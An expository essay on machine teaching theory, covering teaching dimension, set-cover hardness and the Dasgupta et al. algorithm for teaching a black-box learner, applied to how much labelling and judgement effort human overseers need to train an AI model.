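# The cost to overseers of training a model without knowing how it learns

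## Teaching, learning and what an overseer can know about a model

*Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines machine teaching as the problem of finding an optimal training set for a given learning algorithm and a given target, which is what the learner should end up doing. Ordinary machine learning works in the opposite direction, starting from the data and searching for a model that fits them.

The subject took shape around 1990. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, asked when a few well-chosen examples will lead every learner whose hypothesis is consistent with them to the same concept. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, independently developed the same framework and named its basic measure the teaching dimension. Researchers have since applied the idea to tutoring software, where the learner is a human student, and to data poisoning,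 where the teacher is an attacker who inserts altered examples into someone else's training set.

A teacher who already knows something still has to get it across to the learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot transfer that ability directly into a student's head, and so picks rocks to show the student. Similarly, people who train AI models can often tell a good answer from a bad one, but they cannot write that preference into a network's weights by hand, so they convey it through labels, demonstrations, comparisons between answers, or rewards. Here, the overseer is whoever supplies this material, and the oversight signal is the material itself. How much of this signal a model needs depends heavily on whether the overseer knows how the model learns, as a very small example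 shows.

### Two examples in place of a thousand

The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The correct rule labels a number positive if it is at or above some threshold and negative otherwise. The learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

If the learner receives n random examples spread evenly over the interval, the gap between the highest negative and the lowest positive is about 1/n. The threshold could be anywhere in that gap, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. If the learner can choose which numbers to ask about, it can run a binary search, which halves the gap with each answer and needs only about 10 queries. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, a negative just below it and a positive just above it, no more than 0.001 apart. Zhu and colleagues point out that two examples are enough however small an error the teacher demands.

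A learner that asks its own questions can never identify a rule from fewer examples than the best teacher would need. Goldman and Kearns explain that if a series of questions and answers identifies the rule, a teacher could have supplied the same series without being asked.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, make the same comparison for rules that are conjunctions, such as "feature 1 absent, features 2 and 5 present". With six yes-or-no features, a standard bound requires 96 random examples to be 95 per cent sure of learning a rule with at most 10 per cent error. A learner that chooses its own queries needs between 10 and 64, and a teacher needs at most seven. The figure of 96 somewhat exaggerates the advantage of teaching, since six such features allow only 64 distinct inputs. But the 96 examples give only an approximately correct rule, while the teacher's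 seven determine the rule exactly.

All these savings rest on assumptions about the learner. Suppose a teacher wants to teach a threshold of 0.3 and knows only that the learner will choose some threshold that fits the examples. A negative example at 0.1 and a positive one at 0.5 would let the learner choose any threshold between them, with an error of up to 0.2, so the teacher has to place the two examples close together on either side of 0.3. The simplest kind of support vector machine, however, puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, which on a line means halfway between them. Examples at 0.1 and 0.5 therefore teach it the threshold exactly, as does any other pair with 0.3 at its midpoint. Examples at 0.29 and 0.35, though much closer together, would put the boundary at 0.32.

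### Rules, teaching sets and two measures of difficulty

The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules that a learner can adopt. For conjunctions on five features, H contains 243 rules, because a rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. The version space is the part of H that fits every example seen so far. After a negative example at 0.2 and a positive one at 0.6, the threshold learner's version space is the set of thresholds between those two numbers.

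A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits only one rule in H, the target. Goldman and Kearns show how to build one for the conjunction above, "feature 1 absent, features 2 and 5 present", when there are five features in all. The teacher first shows two positive examples that agree on features 1, 2 and 5 but differ on both 3 and 4, which proves that features 3 and 4 do not matter. The teacher then shows three negative examples, each violating exactly one of the three requirements, which proves that all three are necessary. These five examples single out one rule among 243, but only because the learner is restricted to conjunctions. A learner that could adopt any labelling of the 32 possible inputs would need to see all 32.

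The teaching dimension of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest target. For conjunctions on six features it is seven. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a threshold can be chosen to give a single point either label, but no threshold makes the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. The VC dimension governs how many random examples a learner needs, so it describes learning without a teacher.

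A class's teaching dimension can be larger or smaller than its VC dimension, and Goldman and Kearns built small classes that show both cases. In the first, one rule accepts every input and each of the others rejects exactly one. With 1,000 inputs, the VC dimension is 1, since no rule rejects two inputs, but the teaching dimension is 1,000, because a teacher of the accept-everything rule has to rule out the other rules one by one. The second class has eight rules and eleven inputs. Each rule accepts exactly one of the first eight inputs, a different one for each rule, and its labels on the last three spell out its number in binary. A single example identifies any rule, so the teaching dimension is 1, while the VC dimension is 3.

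The contrast in the first class depends largely on the standard of success. Any two of its rules disagree on at most two inputs in a thousand, so a learner that only has to be nearly right needs very little data. The thousand examples are needed only for certainty about every input. An overseer worried about one rare and damaging exception may well want that certainty, and knowing more about the learner would then help. If the overseer could establish that the learner is capable of only ten of the exceptions, ten examples would be enough. *Teaching a black-box learner* shows that an overseer who fixes the examples in advance without knowing H must in general label every input.

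### What there is to know about a learner

The teacher in Goldman and Kearns's model knows H and knows that the learner will never contradict an example, but doesn't know which of the fitting rules the learner prefers. This restriction is deliberate. If a teacher and a learner could agree on a private code, the teacher could identify the target through the choice of example, and every class would be trivial to teach. Requiring success with every consistent learner rules out such a code, but it also prevents the teacher from using any legitimate knowledge of how the learner chooses.

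Zhu and colleagues put that knowledge back in. They write teaching as one optimisation problem wrapped around another, a form that mathematicians call bilevel:

minimise over D: TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

D is the training set, θ̂ is the model that the learner produces from D, and η is the weight the teacher gives to the cost. The learner solves the inner problem of turning data into a model, while the teacher solves the outer problem by searching over possible training sets and predicting the learner's response to each. The teaching dimension is the special case in which cost is the number of examples, the learner keeps a version space, and the teacher requires that space to contain only the target.

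An example from the same overview shows how closely the right data depend on the learner. The target is a line through the origin with slope 1. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, learns it from one point on the line, say x = 1 and y = 1. Ridge regression adds a penalty that pulls slopes towards zero, and with a penalty weight of 1 it learns a slope of one half from that point. To teach it the correct slope, the teacher has to show it a false example, x = 1 and y = 2. If the teacher has misjudged the learner and its penalty weight is really 2, the same example produces a slope of two thirds.

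When the teacher knows that the learner is a ridge regression but does not know the penalty weight, no finite training set is guaranteed to teach the slope exactly. But the teacher can show the learner a few examples, ask it a quiz question, which is a request for its prediction on a new input, and work out the weight from the answer. (Theorists call this request a probe, but researchers who study the insides of networks use that word for a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations.) In the most extreme case, the teacher assumes nothing about the learner and sees only its performance after training.

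A learner's starting inclinations can matter as much as its update rule. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, by Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, gives an example with ten rules on five inputs. A learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples needs three examples to reach the target rule, which accepts inputs 1, 2 and 4. Another learner starts from the rule that accepts only inputs 1 and 2 and, whenever an example contradicts its current rule, moves to the fitting rule that differs from it on the fewest inputs. This learner reaches the target after a single positive label on input 4. Since the rules and the target are the same in both cases, the two saved examples come entirely from knowing where the learner starts and how it moves. Mansouri and colleagues could choose preferences that reduce the number of examples needed, but an overseer has to accept a model's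 inclinations largely as they are. Some learners also expect to be taught and so infer more from each example, but that is a further assumption, which ordinary training does not supply.

### Knowing the learner does not make the examples easy to find

A teacher who knows H fully must still search for the smallest teaching set. Goldman and Kearns proved that this is the same problem as minimum set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Each input eliminates the rules in H that label it differently from the target, and the teacher wants the fewest inputs that together eliminate every rule except the target.

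A greedy teacher picks, at each step, the input that eliminates the most remaining rivals, but this can take more examples than necessary. Suppose there are six rivals. Input A eliminates rivals 1, 2, 3 and 4; input B eliminates 1, 2 and 5; input C eliminates 3, 4 and 6; every other input eliminates at most one. The greedy teacher starts with A and then needs B and C as well, although B and C alone would have been enough. Shinohara and Miyano showed that finding the true minimum is NP-complete, so no efficient method solves every case unless P equals NP, an open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. They also showed that the number of examples the greedy method uses is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

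That guarantee is hard to use in practice, because the greedy teacher has to go through the rivals, and 30 yes-or-no features allow about 200 trillion conjunctions. A teacher who understands how the rules in a class differ from one another can avoid this search, but a bare list of the rules doesn't provide that understanding. The recipe for conjunctions described above uses it to produce a smallest possible teaching set, of at most 31 examples, without listing any rivals.

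### The overseer as teacher

In AI training, the overseer is the teacher and the learner is the whole training process, which includes the network's architecture, its starting weights and the procedure that updates them. The starting weights are included because the same network trained from different ones may end up with a different rule. Behavioural testing corresponds to quizzing, in which the overseer gives the model a case and sees what it does. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, can supply the other kinds of knowledge. It may show which rules a network can represent, which of several rules that fit the examples it is already biased towards, how a given example will change it, or which features of the input it tracks internally.

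Alignment researchers have posed the teacher's problem for neural networks. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ask what training data will lead to a specified form of generalisation, and call this the dual of interpretability. Their method estimates how measures of a network's internal structure respond to small changes in the mix of training data, then inverts the relationship to find the change in the data that would produce a desired structure. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a similar open question, called the "data distribution compiler", about how to engineer a training distribution from a specification of the properties a model should have. According to the agenda, the question matters because infinitely many functions can match the same training data (in teaching terms, they all remain in the version space) and still differ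 elsewhere, and the inclinations built into the training process decide which of them the model learns.

The correspondence is an analogy, and it is loose in places. The theorems assume a learner that never contradicts an example and, for the most part, a class of rules that someone could write down, but training a large network guarantees neither. They also assume that the teacher knows the right answer in every case, but as AISI stresses, people cannot reliably judge AI behaviour in every situation.

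The developer of a language model has the code, the starting weights and the learning rate, so Zhu and colleagues would class the model as a fully transparent learner. Yet the developer usually cannot say what a given dataset will teach the model without training on it. Knowing how a model learns reduces the need for oversight only if it lets the overseer predict the outcome with less work than training takes.

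### What oversight costs

The theory usually counts the examples given to the learner, but teaching also takes judgements, quiz questions and computation. A judgement is the overseer's decision about the right answer in a particular case, whether or not the learner ever sees it.

The threshold example separates the first two. The teacher who needed only two examples already knew where the threshold was. Someone rating a model's answers is closer to an overseer who can say whether any particular number is positive but can't name the threshold. That overseer has to find the threshold first, which takes about 10 judgements with a binary search, and can then give the learner the closest case on each side. The learner sees only two examples, but the overseer has made as many judgements as if the learner had asked all the questions itself.

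Quiz questions take little effort when the overseer already has the answer and a program can mark the response. When nobody has decided the right answer, each question may also require a judgement. Searching for good data takes computation, and in the bilevel problem every candidate dataset may require a training run to see what it produces.

Some examples take more effort to teach with than others. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) replaces the count of examples with a general measure of effort, and considers a threshold learner that has trouble telling similar items apart. If the effort of teaching with two examples is c divided by the distance between them, the best pair is a distance c apart, rather than as close to the threshold as possible. The teacher accepts some remaining uncertainty about the threshold in exchange for examples that the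 learner can distinguish.

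## A teacher who neither knows nor questions the learner

A teacher who knows H can fix every example in advance, because nothing the learner does would change the choice. A silent teacher also fixes every example in advance, but may have to do so without knowing H. In *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019), Sanjoy Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu, Stefanos Poulis and Xiaojin Zhu worked out how many more examples a teacher may need as a result. Their teacher knows the right label for every input and knows that the learner's hypothesis class is one of k candidates, but not which one. Every candidate contains the target, and t examples would be enough for any of them if the teacher knew which one the learner used.

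One safe strategy is to pool the teaching sets for all k candidates, which takes at most tk examples. The pool includes a teaching set for whichever class the learner has. Dasgupta and colleagues used two constructions to prove that a silent teacher can't, in general, do better. In both, the pool contains every possible input.

### Learners that rely on different features

The first construction is easiest to follow with three features and six inputs. An input is positive if all its feature values are positive, and negative if they are all negative.

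| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | positive |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | positive |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | positive |
| A′ | −1 | −2 | −3 | negative |
| B′ | −2 | −1 | −3 | negative |
| C′ | −2 | −3 | −1 | negative |

Each candidate learner looks at a single feature and labels an input positive if its value on that feature is above some threshold. A threshold of 0 gives the right labels on any of the three features. A teacher who knows which feature the learner uses needs only two examples, the inputs closest to 0 on either side. These are A and A′ for feature 1, B and B′ for feature 2, and C and C′ for feature 3.

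Suppose the teacher doesn't know which feature the learner uses and leaves out A. If the learner uses feature 1, its positive examples are B and C, which both have the value 2 on that feature. A threshold of 1.5 fits all five examples but labels A negative. Leaving out A′ would allow a threshold of −1.5, which labels A′ positive. The same argument applies to B and B′ on feature 2 and to C and C′ on feature 3, so the teacher has to label all six inputs.

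With k features there are k positive inputs and their k mirror images. The i-th positive input has the value 1 on feature i and the numbers from 2 to k, in order, on the other features. On feature i, this input and its mirror image are the two closest to 0, so a learner that uses feature i can get either one wrong if the teacher omits it. A teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses, and doesn't ask, therefore has to label all 2k inputs. Knowing that the learner is simple doesn't reduce this number, because every candidate class has VC dimension 1 and a teaching set of two.

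Which cases are borderline depends on the features the learner uses, so a teacher who does not know the learner may choose the wrong ones. An overseer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests would probably pick requests that people find hard to classify. But if the model classifies requests by length, its borderline cases may look clear to a person.

Experimental evidence suggests that mismatched representations also hamper teaching outside such contrived cases. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a machine teacher revealed one labelled example per category from a grid of items, while the student saw the same items in a different arrangement. Across 480 human participants, students were generally more accurate when the two arrangements matched more closely. A teacher with perfect labels and an alignment score of 0.3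 did about as well as one with 40 per cent of its labels wrong and a score of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, apparently because people did not expect categories to have that shape.

### Learners that make exceptions in different places

In the second construction, the target rule rejects every input. The inputs fall into k regions of equal size, and each candidate learner can adopt either the target or a rule that accepts exactly one input in its own region. With twelve inputs in three regions, a teacher who knows the learner's region needs to label only the four inputs in it. A teacher who doesn't know the region has to label all twelve, because the learner might belong to the region of any omitted input and accept that input.

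All the candidates here represent the inputs in the same way, so an overseer could understand a model's representation perfectly and still not know where the model can draw fine distinctions. In practice, the overseer might know that a model recognises the topic of a request but not whether it could learn an exception for one chemical.

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) considers single-exception rules like those of Goldman and Kearns. If the teacher knows that the learner prefers the rule with no exceptions until an example contradicts it, teaching that rule takes no examples. In the construction above, an overseer who knew that much about the learner's preferences would not have to find out its region at all.

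A general result about *non-clashing* teaching is consistent with this. Such teaching assumes that the learner knows which examples the teacher would use for each rule, and it requires that, for any two rules, the examples for at least one contradict the other. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed to teach a known, cooperative learner in this way is bounded by the VC dimension, which is 1 for each candidate class here, however many inputs its region contains.

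### Tolerating some error

Both constructions have finitely many inputs and require the learner to be correct on every one. To extend the bound to continuous data, Dasgupta and colleagues draw a random sample of on the order of d/ε inputs, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the error rate the teacher will accept. With high probability, a learner that is right on the whole sample will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. The sample then serves as the finite input set, and in the worst case a silent teacher has to label all of it. With d = 1 and ε = 0.001, the sample has on the order of 1,000 examples, about as many as the threshold learner needed with random examples. They conclude that a silent teacher can do no better than provide random examples.

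This equivalence holds only up to a logarithmic factor. According to *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022), a learner that may adopt any rule in its class that fits the examples can need on the order of (d/ε) · log(1/ε) random examples, ignoring a term for the required confidence. A factor like this can arise because random draws repeat inputs. A silent teacher labels each of the six inputs in the table once, while someone drawing them at random would need 14.7 draws on average to see all six.

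The level of tolerance matters far more. Suppose the teacher in the table shows only A and A′. A learner that uses feature 1 then labels every input correctly. A learner that uses feature 2 has seen the values 2 and −2, so it may misplace its threshold and mislabel B or B′, but not both, and it will label the other inputs correctly. The same holds for feature 3, with C and C′. This reasoning goes beyond the published theorem and works for any k. Showing the first positive input and its mirror image leaves every candidate with at most one mistake among the 2k inputs. In the construction with exceptions, no candidate can make more than one mistake even with no teaching.

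As in Goldman and Kearns's class, then, the large teaching sets are needed only to eliminate the last error. The d/ε bound applies when there are so few inputs that a single mistake exceeds the tolerance. If there are a million equally common inputs and the overseer can accept one mistake, an overseer who doesn't know the feature needs no extra examples.

### What a shortlist is worth

Interpretability research is more likely to narrow down the possibilities than to identify a model's rule. The threshold construction allows an exact calculation of how much such partial knowledge helps, although the published theorem covers only the case of no knowledge. Suppose the teacher narrows the k features down to a shortlist of k′ that certainly includes the right one. The two closest inputs for each feature on the list are enough, because they determine the threshold whichever of those features the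 learner uses. The teacher can't drop any of these inputs, by the same argument as before, so the smallest teaching set has exactly 2k′ examples.

One bit of information about the feature halves the list of candidates, which also halves the teaching set. With 524,288 (2^19) features, a teacher with no knowledge needs 1,048,576 examples. A shortlist of ten reduces this to 20, and full knowledge reduces it to two. Most of the reduction comes early, since the first halving removes 524,288 examples, while going from ten features to one removes only 18. An overseer who can rule out most of what a model might be relying on therefore gets nearly all the benefit, even without knowing which of the remaining features it uses.

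The figure of 524,288 comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released a collection of sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, for Google's Gemma 2 language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and several of these dictionaries have 524,288 entries. But researchers choose the dictionary's size, and for one layer of the smallest model they trained seven sizes, from 16,384 entries to 1,048,576. If each entry counted as a candidate feature, the number of examples the silent teacher needs for that same layer would range from about 33,000 to 2.1 million. Trained networks also combine many features, whereas each learner in the construction uses only one.

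The halving rule depends on no two candidates sharing a useful example. It also holds for the construction with exceptions, where a shortlist of k′ regions requires k′t examples, but there the teacher must still give t examples even when it knows the exact region. A different rule applies when candidates share examples.

### When one set serves many learners

The lower bounds describe worst cases, which is an obvious objection to them. In both constructions, the mistakes the teacher must rule out are tiny and fall on different inputs for different candidates. Suppose instead that ten wrong rules each mislabel 100 inputs out of 1,000. If they all mislabel the same 100, one example from that set eliminates all ten rules, and 30 random examples have about a 96 per cent chance of including one. If no two rules mislabel the same input, the teacher needs at least ten examples, one for each rule.

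The bounds also assume that the learner may pick the worst rule that fits the examples. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) proves better bounds for teachers who interact with the learner, when the learner picks at random among the fitting rules or prefers rules close to its current one. Even a teacher who doesn't interact with the learner can gain a lot from knowing how it chooses. If every candidate in the threshold construction puts its threshold halfway between the nearest examples, as the support vector machine on a line does, then the two examples A and A′ are enough to place it at 0 on every feature. They teach all 524,288 candidates perfectly, so the teacher doesn't need to know which feature the learner uses.

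A teacher who neither knows nor questions the learner needs a training set that works whichever of k learners turns up. Such a set would also work for all k at once, so the teacher has the same problem as one who must teach k different learners with the same examples. Zhu, Liu and Lopes studied that problem in *No Learner Left Behind* (2017), for a teacher who knows all the learners and wants even the worst of them to end up close to the target. They found that, for two kinds of learner, the number of examples needed depends on how far apart the learners are, not on how many there are.

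In one case, each learner estimates an average by combining the examples with its own initial guess. If each learner gives its guess the same weight as one example, n examples shrink the disagreement between learners by a factor of n + 1. If the initial guesses span a range of 2 and every learner has to finish within 0.1 of the target, the final estimates can span at most 0.2. This tenfold reduction takes nine examples, regardless of the number of learners. Doubling the initial range raises the number of examples to 19.

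Zhu, Liu and Lopes also consider ridge regression learners with differing penalty weights, which rule out exact teaching. They simulated 1,000 such learners, with weights from 0.1 to 10, and required each to learn a slope of 1 to within 0.1. One shared set of 45 examples was enough, all of them the same point, x = 1 and y = 1.101. When the teacher could sort the learners into 12 groups with similar weights, each group needed just one example of its own. An overseer with a single model would therefore need one example rather than 45 if they knew which group the model belonged to.

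How much partial knowledge helps here depends on what it rules out. By their formula, an overseer who learns that the weight is in the lower half of the range needs 23 examples, and one who learns that it is in the upper half needs 18. But when they assigned learners to groups at random, each group needed about as many examples as the whole class, because it still contained the extremes. Eliminating a random half of the candidates therefore barely reduces the number of examples needed, whereas eliminating any half of the features in the threshold construction halves it.

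When learners differ in more than one respect, the number of examples needed to teach them together depends on how many independent directions they differ in. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2019) considers learners that adjust the weights of a linear model step by step, starting from different points and learning at different speeds. The teacher can see every learner's weights throughout, and needs a number of shared examples proportional to the number of directions in which the learners' errors lie. For 300 learners with 25 weights each, there are at most 25 such directions, whereas teaching each learner separately would take 300 times as many examples as teaching one.

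There is some evidence that real language models overlap in this way. Developers often choose training data by testing it on small models before training a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that changes in training data generally have highly correlated effects on the predictions of small and large language models. An overseer who doesn't know exactly how a large model learns can therefore still learn a good deal about a dataset's broad effects from a smaller model. But the correlation is not perfect, and even when it is high across many predictions, the two models may make different rare mistakes, the kind that make the silent teacher's task so demanding.

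## A teacher who quizzes an unknown learner

A silent teacher may have to label every input, because any of them could be a borderline case for the learner. A teacher who can quiz the learner can find which inputs it gets wrong and teach only those. *Teaching a black-box learner* works out how many examples this takes when the teacher knows little about the hypothesis class except that it contains the target. In each round, the teacher gives the learner one or more examples, and the learner returns a classifier that fits every example so far. The teacher cannot look inside the classifier but can run it on any input.

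A silent teacher needs 1,048,576 examples for the learners described earlier, which each put a threshold on one of 524,288 features. A teacher who asks quiz questions needs at most six, and does not have to find out which feature the learner uses. The teacher looks for any mistake, shows the learner the correct label, and repeats. If the learner mislabels a positive input, that input must have a lower value on the learner's feature than every positive example so far, because the learner's threshold lies below all of those. The positive inputs in the construction take at most three different values on any one feature, so the learner can make at most three such mistakes. By symmetry, it can make at most three on negative inputs.

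### Choosing which mistakes to teach

Teaching whichever mistake turns up can take many more examples than necessary. Suppose a learner has 1,000 wrong rules available, and each mislabels input A along with 99 inputs that no other rule gets wrong. Teaching A would eliminate all 1,000 rules. But a teacher who doesn't know which rules the learner has available sees only the current rule's 100 mistakes, and in the first round nothing distinguishes A from the rest. A teacher who picks one mistake at random each round will take about 100 rounds on average to pick A.

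Over several rounds, A does stand out, because the learner keeps getting it wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm gives each input a weight that grows when the learner mislabels it. Below, m is the number of inputs, N is an upper bound on the number of rules in H, and δ is the probability of failure that the teacher will accept.

1. Give every input a weight of 1/m. Draw a random threshold for each input from an exponential distribution with rate ln(N/δ), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones.
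2. Quiz the learner's current classifier on every input. If it makes no mistakes, stop.
3. If the weights of the missed inputs add up to less than 1, double them all, and keep doubling until they add up to at least 1.
4. Whenever a doubling takes an input's weight past its threshold, give the learner that input with its correct label.
5. Collect the learner's new classifier and return to step 2.

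The example has 99,001 inputs, and with δ = 0.1 the thresholds average about 0.11. In the first round, the teacher doubles the weights of the 100 missed inputs ten times, which brings each to about 0.01. About nine of them pass their thresholds, but A probably doesn't. The learner then moves to another wrong rule, which misses A and 99 new inputs. A now has about a thousand times the weight of each new input, and seven more doublings take it to 1.3. That is almost certainly above its threshold, so the teacher shows A, which eliminates every remaining wrong rule. On average, the teacher gives about 11 examples over the two rounds.

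### Why the method works without knowing H

Choosing examples for a known learner is a set cover problem, but a teacher who doesn't know H has no list of rivals to eliminate. Quizzing turns teaching into online set cover, a version computer scientists had already studied, in which rivals arrive one at a time and the solver must deal with each on arrival. Each wrong classifier the learner returns is a new rival, and the inputs it misclassifies are exactly those that would eliminate it. Dasgupta and colleagues could therefore adapt an existing algorithm for online set cover.

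Their proof first bounds the total weight. Let t be the size of the smallest teaching set. Only a correct rule fits the whole set, so every wrong rule mislabels at least one of its t inputs, and each doubling step doubles the weight of at least one of them. A weight starts at 1/m and can never exceed 2, because the teacher doubles weights only while the ones being doubled add up to less than 1. The weight of each of the t inputs can therefore double at most lg(2m) times, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, so the teacher can make at most t lg(2m) doubling steps. Each step adds at most 1 to the total weight, which starts at 1 and so never exceeds 1 + t lg(2m).

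With probability at least 1 − δ, the examples eliminate every wrong rule whose missed inputs have a total weight of at least 1. To prove this, let λ = ln(N/δ). An input with weight w stays below its random threshold with probability e^(−λw), so the probability that all of such a rule's missed inputs stay below their thresholds is at most e^(−λ) = δ/N. There are at most N rules, so the probability that any such rule remains is at most δ.

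It remains to count the examples. The teacher shows an input of final weight w with probability at most λw. Adding this up over all the inputs, and taking N to be the size of H, gives an expected number of examples of at most

(1 + t lg(2|X|)) · ln(|H|/δ)

where |X| is the number of inputs and |H| the number of rules.

*Aprendizado com Restrição de Tempo*, a doctoral thesis by Freitas Filho (2023), explains and repairs a gap in the middle step of the published proof. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the weights were fixed in advance, but the examples the teacher shows influence the learner's next rule, and that rule determines which weights the teacher doubles next. The repair uses a lemma about sequences of coin flips whose odds depend on earlier results, and the theorem still holds.

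### From a million examples to 695

For example, a class might have a teaching set of two, a VC dimension of 1 and 2^20 (1,048,576) inputs. A class with VC dimension 1 can label those inputs in at most 1,048,577 ways, which limits the size of H. With δ = 0.1, the first factor is 1 + 2 × 21 = 43 and the logarithm is about 16.2, so the teacher needs at most about 695 examples on average. A teacher who knows the learner needs two, and a silent teacher may need all 1,048,576. If the number of inputs doubles, the silent teacher may need another million examples, while the quizzing teacher's bound rises by only about 64.

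The bound has to cover every class of this size, so it can be far too high for a particular one, as it was for the one-feature learners, which needed only six examples. It is also useless when there are few inputs, since for a class like this one it is smaller than |X| only when there are more than about 120 inputs.

### The examples fall but the judgements do not

To shorten the list of examples, the teacher has to ask many quiz questions. In the case above, the algorithm can run for 42 rounds and quiz the learner on every input in each round, for a total of about 44 million questions. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method better suited to teaching machines than people.

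An overseer may be able to run a model on 44 million inputs easily, but spotting the mistakes requires the correct answer to every question. The answers stay the same from round to round, so the overseer needs each one only once. That still takes 1,048,576 judgements, as many as a silent teacher makes, even though quizzing cuts the number of teaching examples by a factor of about 1,500.

In general, the teacher cannot avoid this by choosing better questions. Suppose each region in the earlier construction with exceptions is a single input, so that each candidate learner can adopt either the target, which rejects everything, or a rule that accepts only its own input. If the teacher has neither asked about an input nor taught it, the learner may be the candidate that accepts it, since that candidate's answers would match the target on every other input. The teacher must therefore quiz or teach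 every input, and needs the correct label either way. A teacher who knew which candidate the learner was would need only one example and one judgement.

Tolerating some error reduces the numbers, but an overseer who doesn't know how the learner learns must still judge many more inputs than one who does. With a VC dimension of 1 and an acceptable error rate of 0.001, a sample of about 1,000 inputs replaces the full set. The bound is then about 211 examples, but the overseer must still judge all 1,000 inputs. If the overseer knows that the learner is a threshold on a line, a binary search requires judging only about ten.

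So this algorithm helps when correct labels already exist or a program can produce them, and the limit is how many examples the learner can take in. It helps little if most of the overseer's effort goes into deciding the right answers.

### When the learner reports its uncertainty

Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a learner that reveals more. It answers a quiz question with a label if all the rules that still fit its examples agree on that label, and with "?" if they disagree. The teacher goes through the inputs once in random order and teaches an input only when the learner answers "?". This procedure follows an active learning method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, in which the learner asks for a label whenever the remaining rules disagree.

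The number of examples now depends on how widely the mistakes of nearly correct rules are spread. The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures this. For any number r, take all the rules that make at most r mistakes, count the inputs that at least one of them gets wrong, and divide by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach. If ten wrong rules all mislabel the same 100 inputs, θ is 1, and if each mislabels a different 100, θ is 10. For thresholds on a line θ is 2, however many inputs there are, because a rule with at most r mistakes can be wrong only about the r inputs nearest the true threshold on one side or the other. The expected number of examples is at most

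2 + θ · ln|X| · ln(|H| · |X|)

For thresholds on a line with 2^20 inputs, this comes to about 771, slightly worse than the 695 for plain quizzing. The true figure is much lower, about 27 examples on average when half the inputs lie on each side of the threshold. An input gets a "?" only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier input on its side, and the chance of this is 1/k for the kth input on that side.

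The more important gain is that the overseer makes fewer judgements. The target is always among the rules that fit the examples, so any answer on which all those rules agree must be correct, and the overseer doesn't need to check it. The overseer has to label only the cases where the learner answers "?", about 27 here instead of 1,048,576. The guarantee is also stronger. Once no "?" answers remain, the target is the only rule left, whereas plain quizzing stops as soon as the current classifier is right everywhere, even if the learner could still adopt a different rule that fits its examples.

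Uncertainty reports don't reduce the number of inputs the teacher has to ask about, since the argument with one candidate per input applies here too. They also don't help with exceptions that the learner really can make. In the earlier construction with twelve inputs in three regions, the learner would answer "?" on the four inputs in its own region, and the teacher would have to teach all four. The reports would let the teacher skip examples for the other eight.

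Getting such reports from a real model would be difficult. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a machine can answer each question by checking whether some rule in H fits its examples when the new input is labelled positive, and then whether some rule fits when it is labelled negative. For 2^20 inputs, that takes about two million attempts to fit the data. A neural network's stated confidence is easier to obtain, but it does not show that every rule the network could have adopted agrees. The reduction in judgements also depends on H containing the target. If it doesn't, all the remaining rules may agree on a wrong answer, and an overseer who checks only the "?" answers will miss it.

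### Shrinking real datasets

Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether plain quizzing could shrink training sets that were already labelled. On 4,000 artificial points forming two interlocking crescents, the algorithm chose 19 teaching examples for a support vector machine. The same machine had 123 support vectors, the points that determine its boundary, when trained on all 4,000 points. The algorithm supplied the 19 examples in five batches, and the first batch of two brought accuracy above 75 per cent. If training time grows with the square of the number of examples, the five training runs together take less than a ten-thousandth of the time of one run on the full set, not counting the time spent quizzing.

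From MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the algorithm chose 4,445. Nearly all of them were among the 32,320 support vectors of the machine trained on the full set.

In these experiments the algorithm stopped once accuracy was within 0.01 of what the learner achieved with the full data, so it did not find exact teaching sets as the theorem defines them. On MNIST, a gap of 0.01 allows up to 600 additional errors. The stopping rule also depends on the accuracy of full training, which a teacher hoping to avoid full training would not know.

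Cicalese and colleagues compared their own version of the algorithm with a teacher who gives random examples. They used 12 real datasets and two learners, a random forest and LightGBM, which each combine many decision trees. Freitas Filho, one of the team, reports how much of each dataset the learners needed, on average, to reach a given share of the accuracy they had when trained on all of it.

| Learner and teacher | 90% of full accuracy | 95% | 99% |
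|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, quizzing | 10.1% of the data | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| Random forest, random examples | 14.7% | 30.4% | 59.9% |
| LightGBM, quizzing | 2.8% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| LightGBM, random examples | 3.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |

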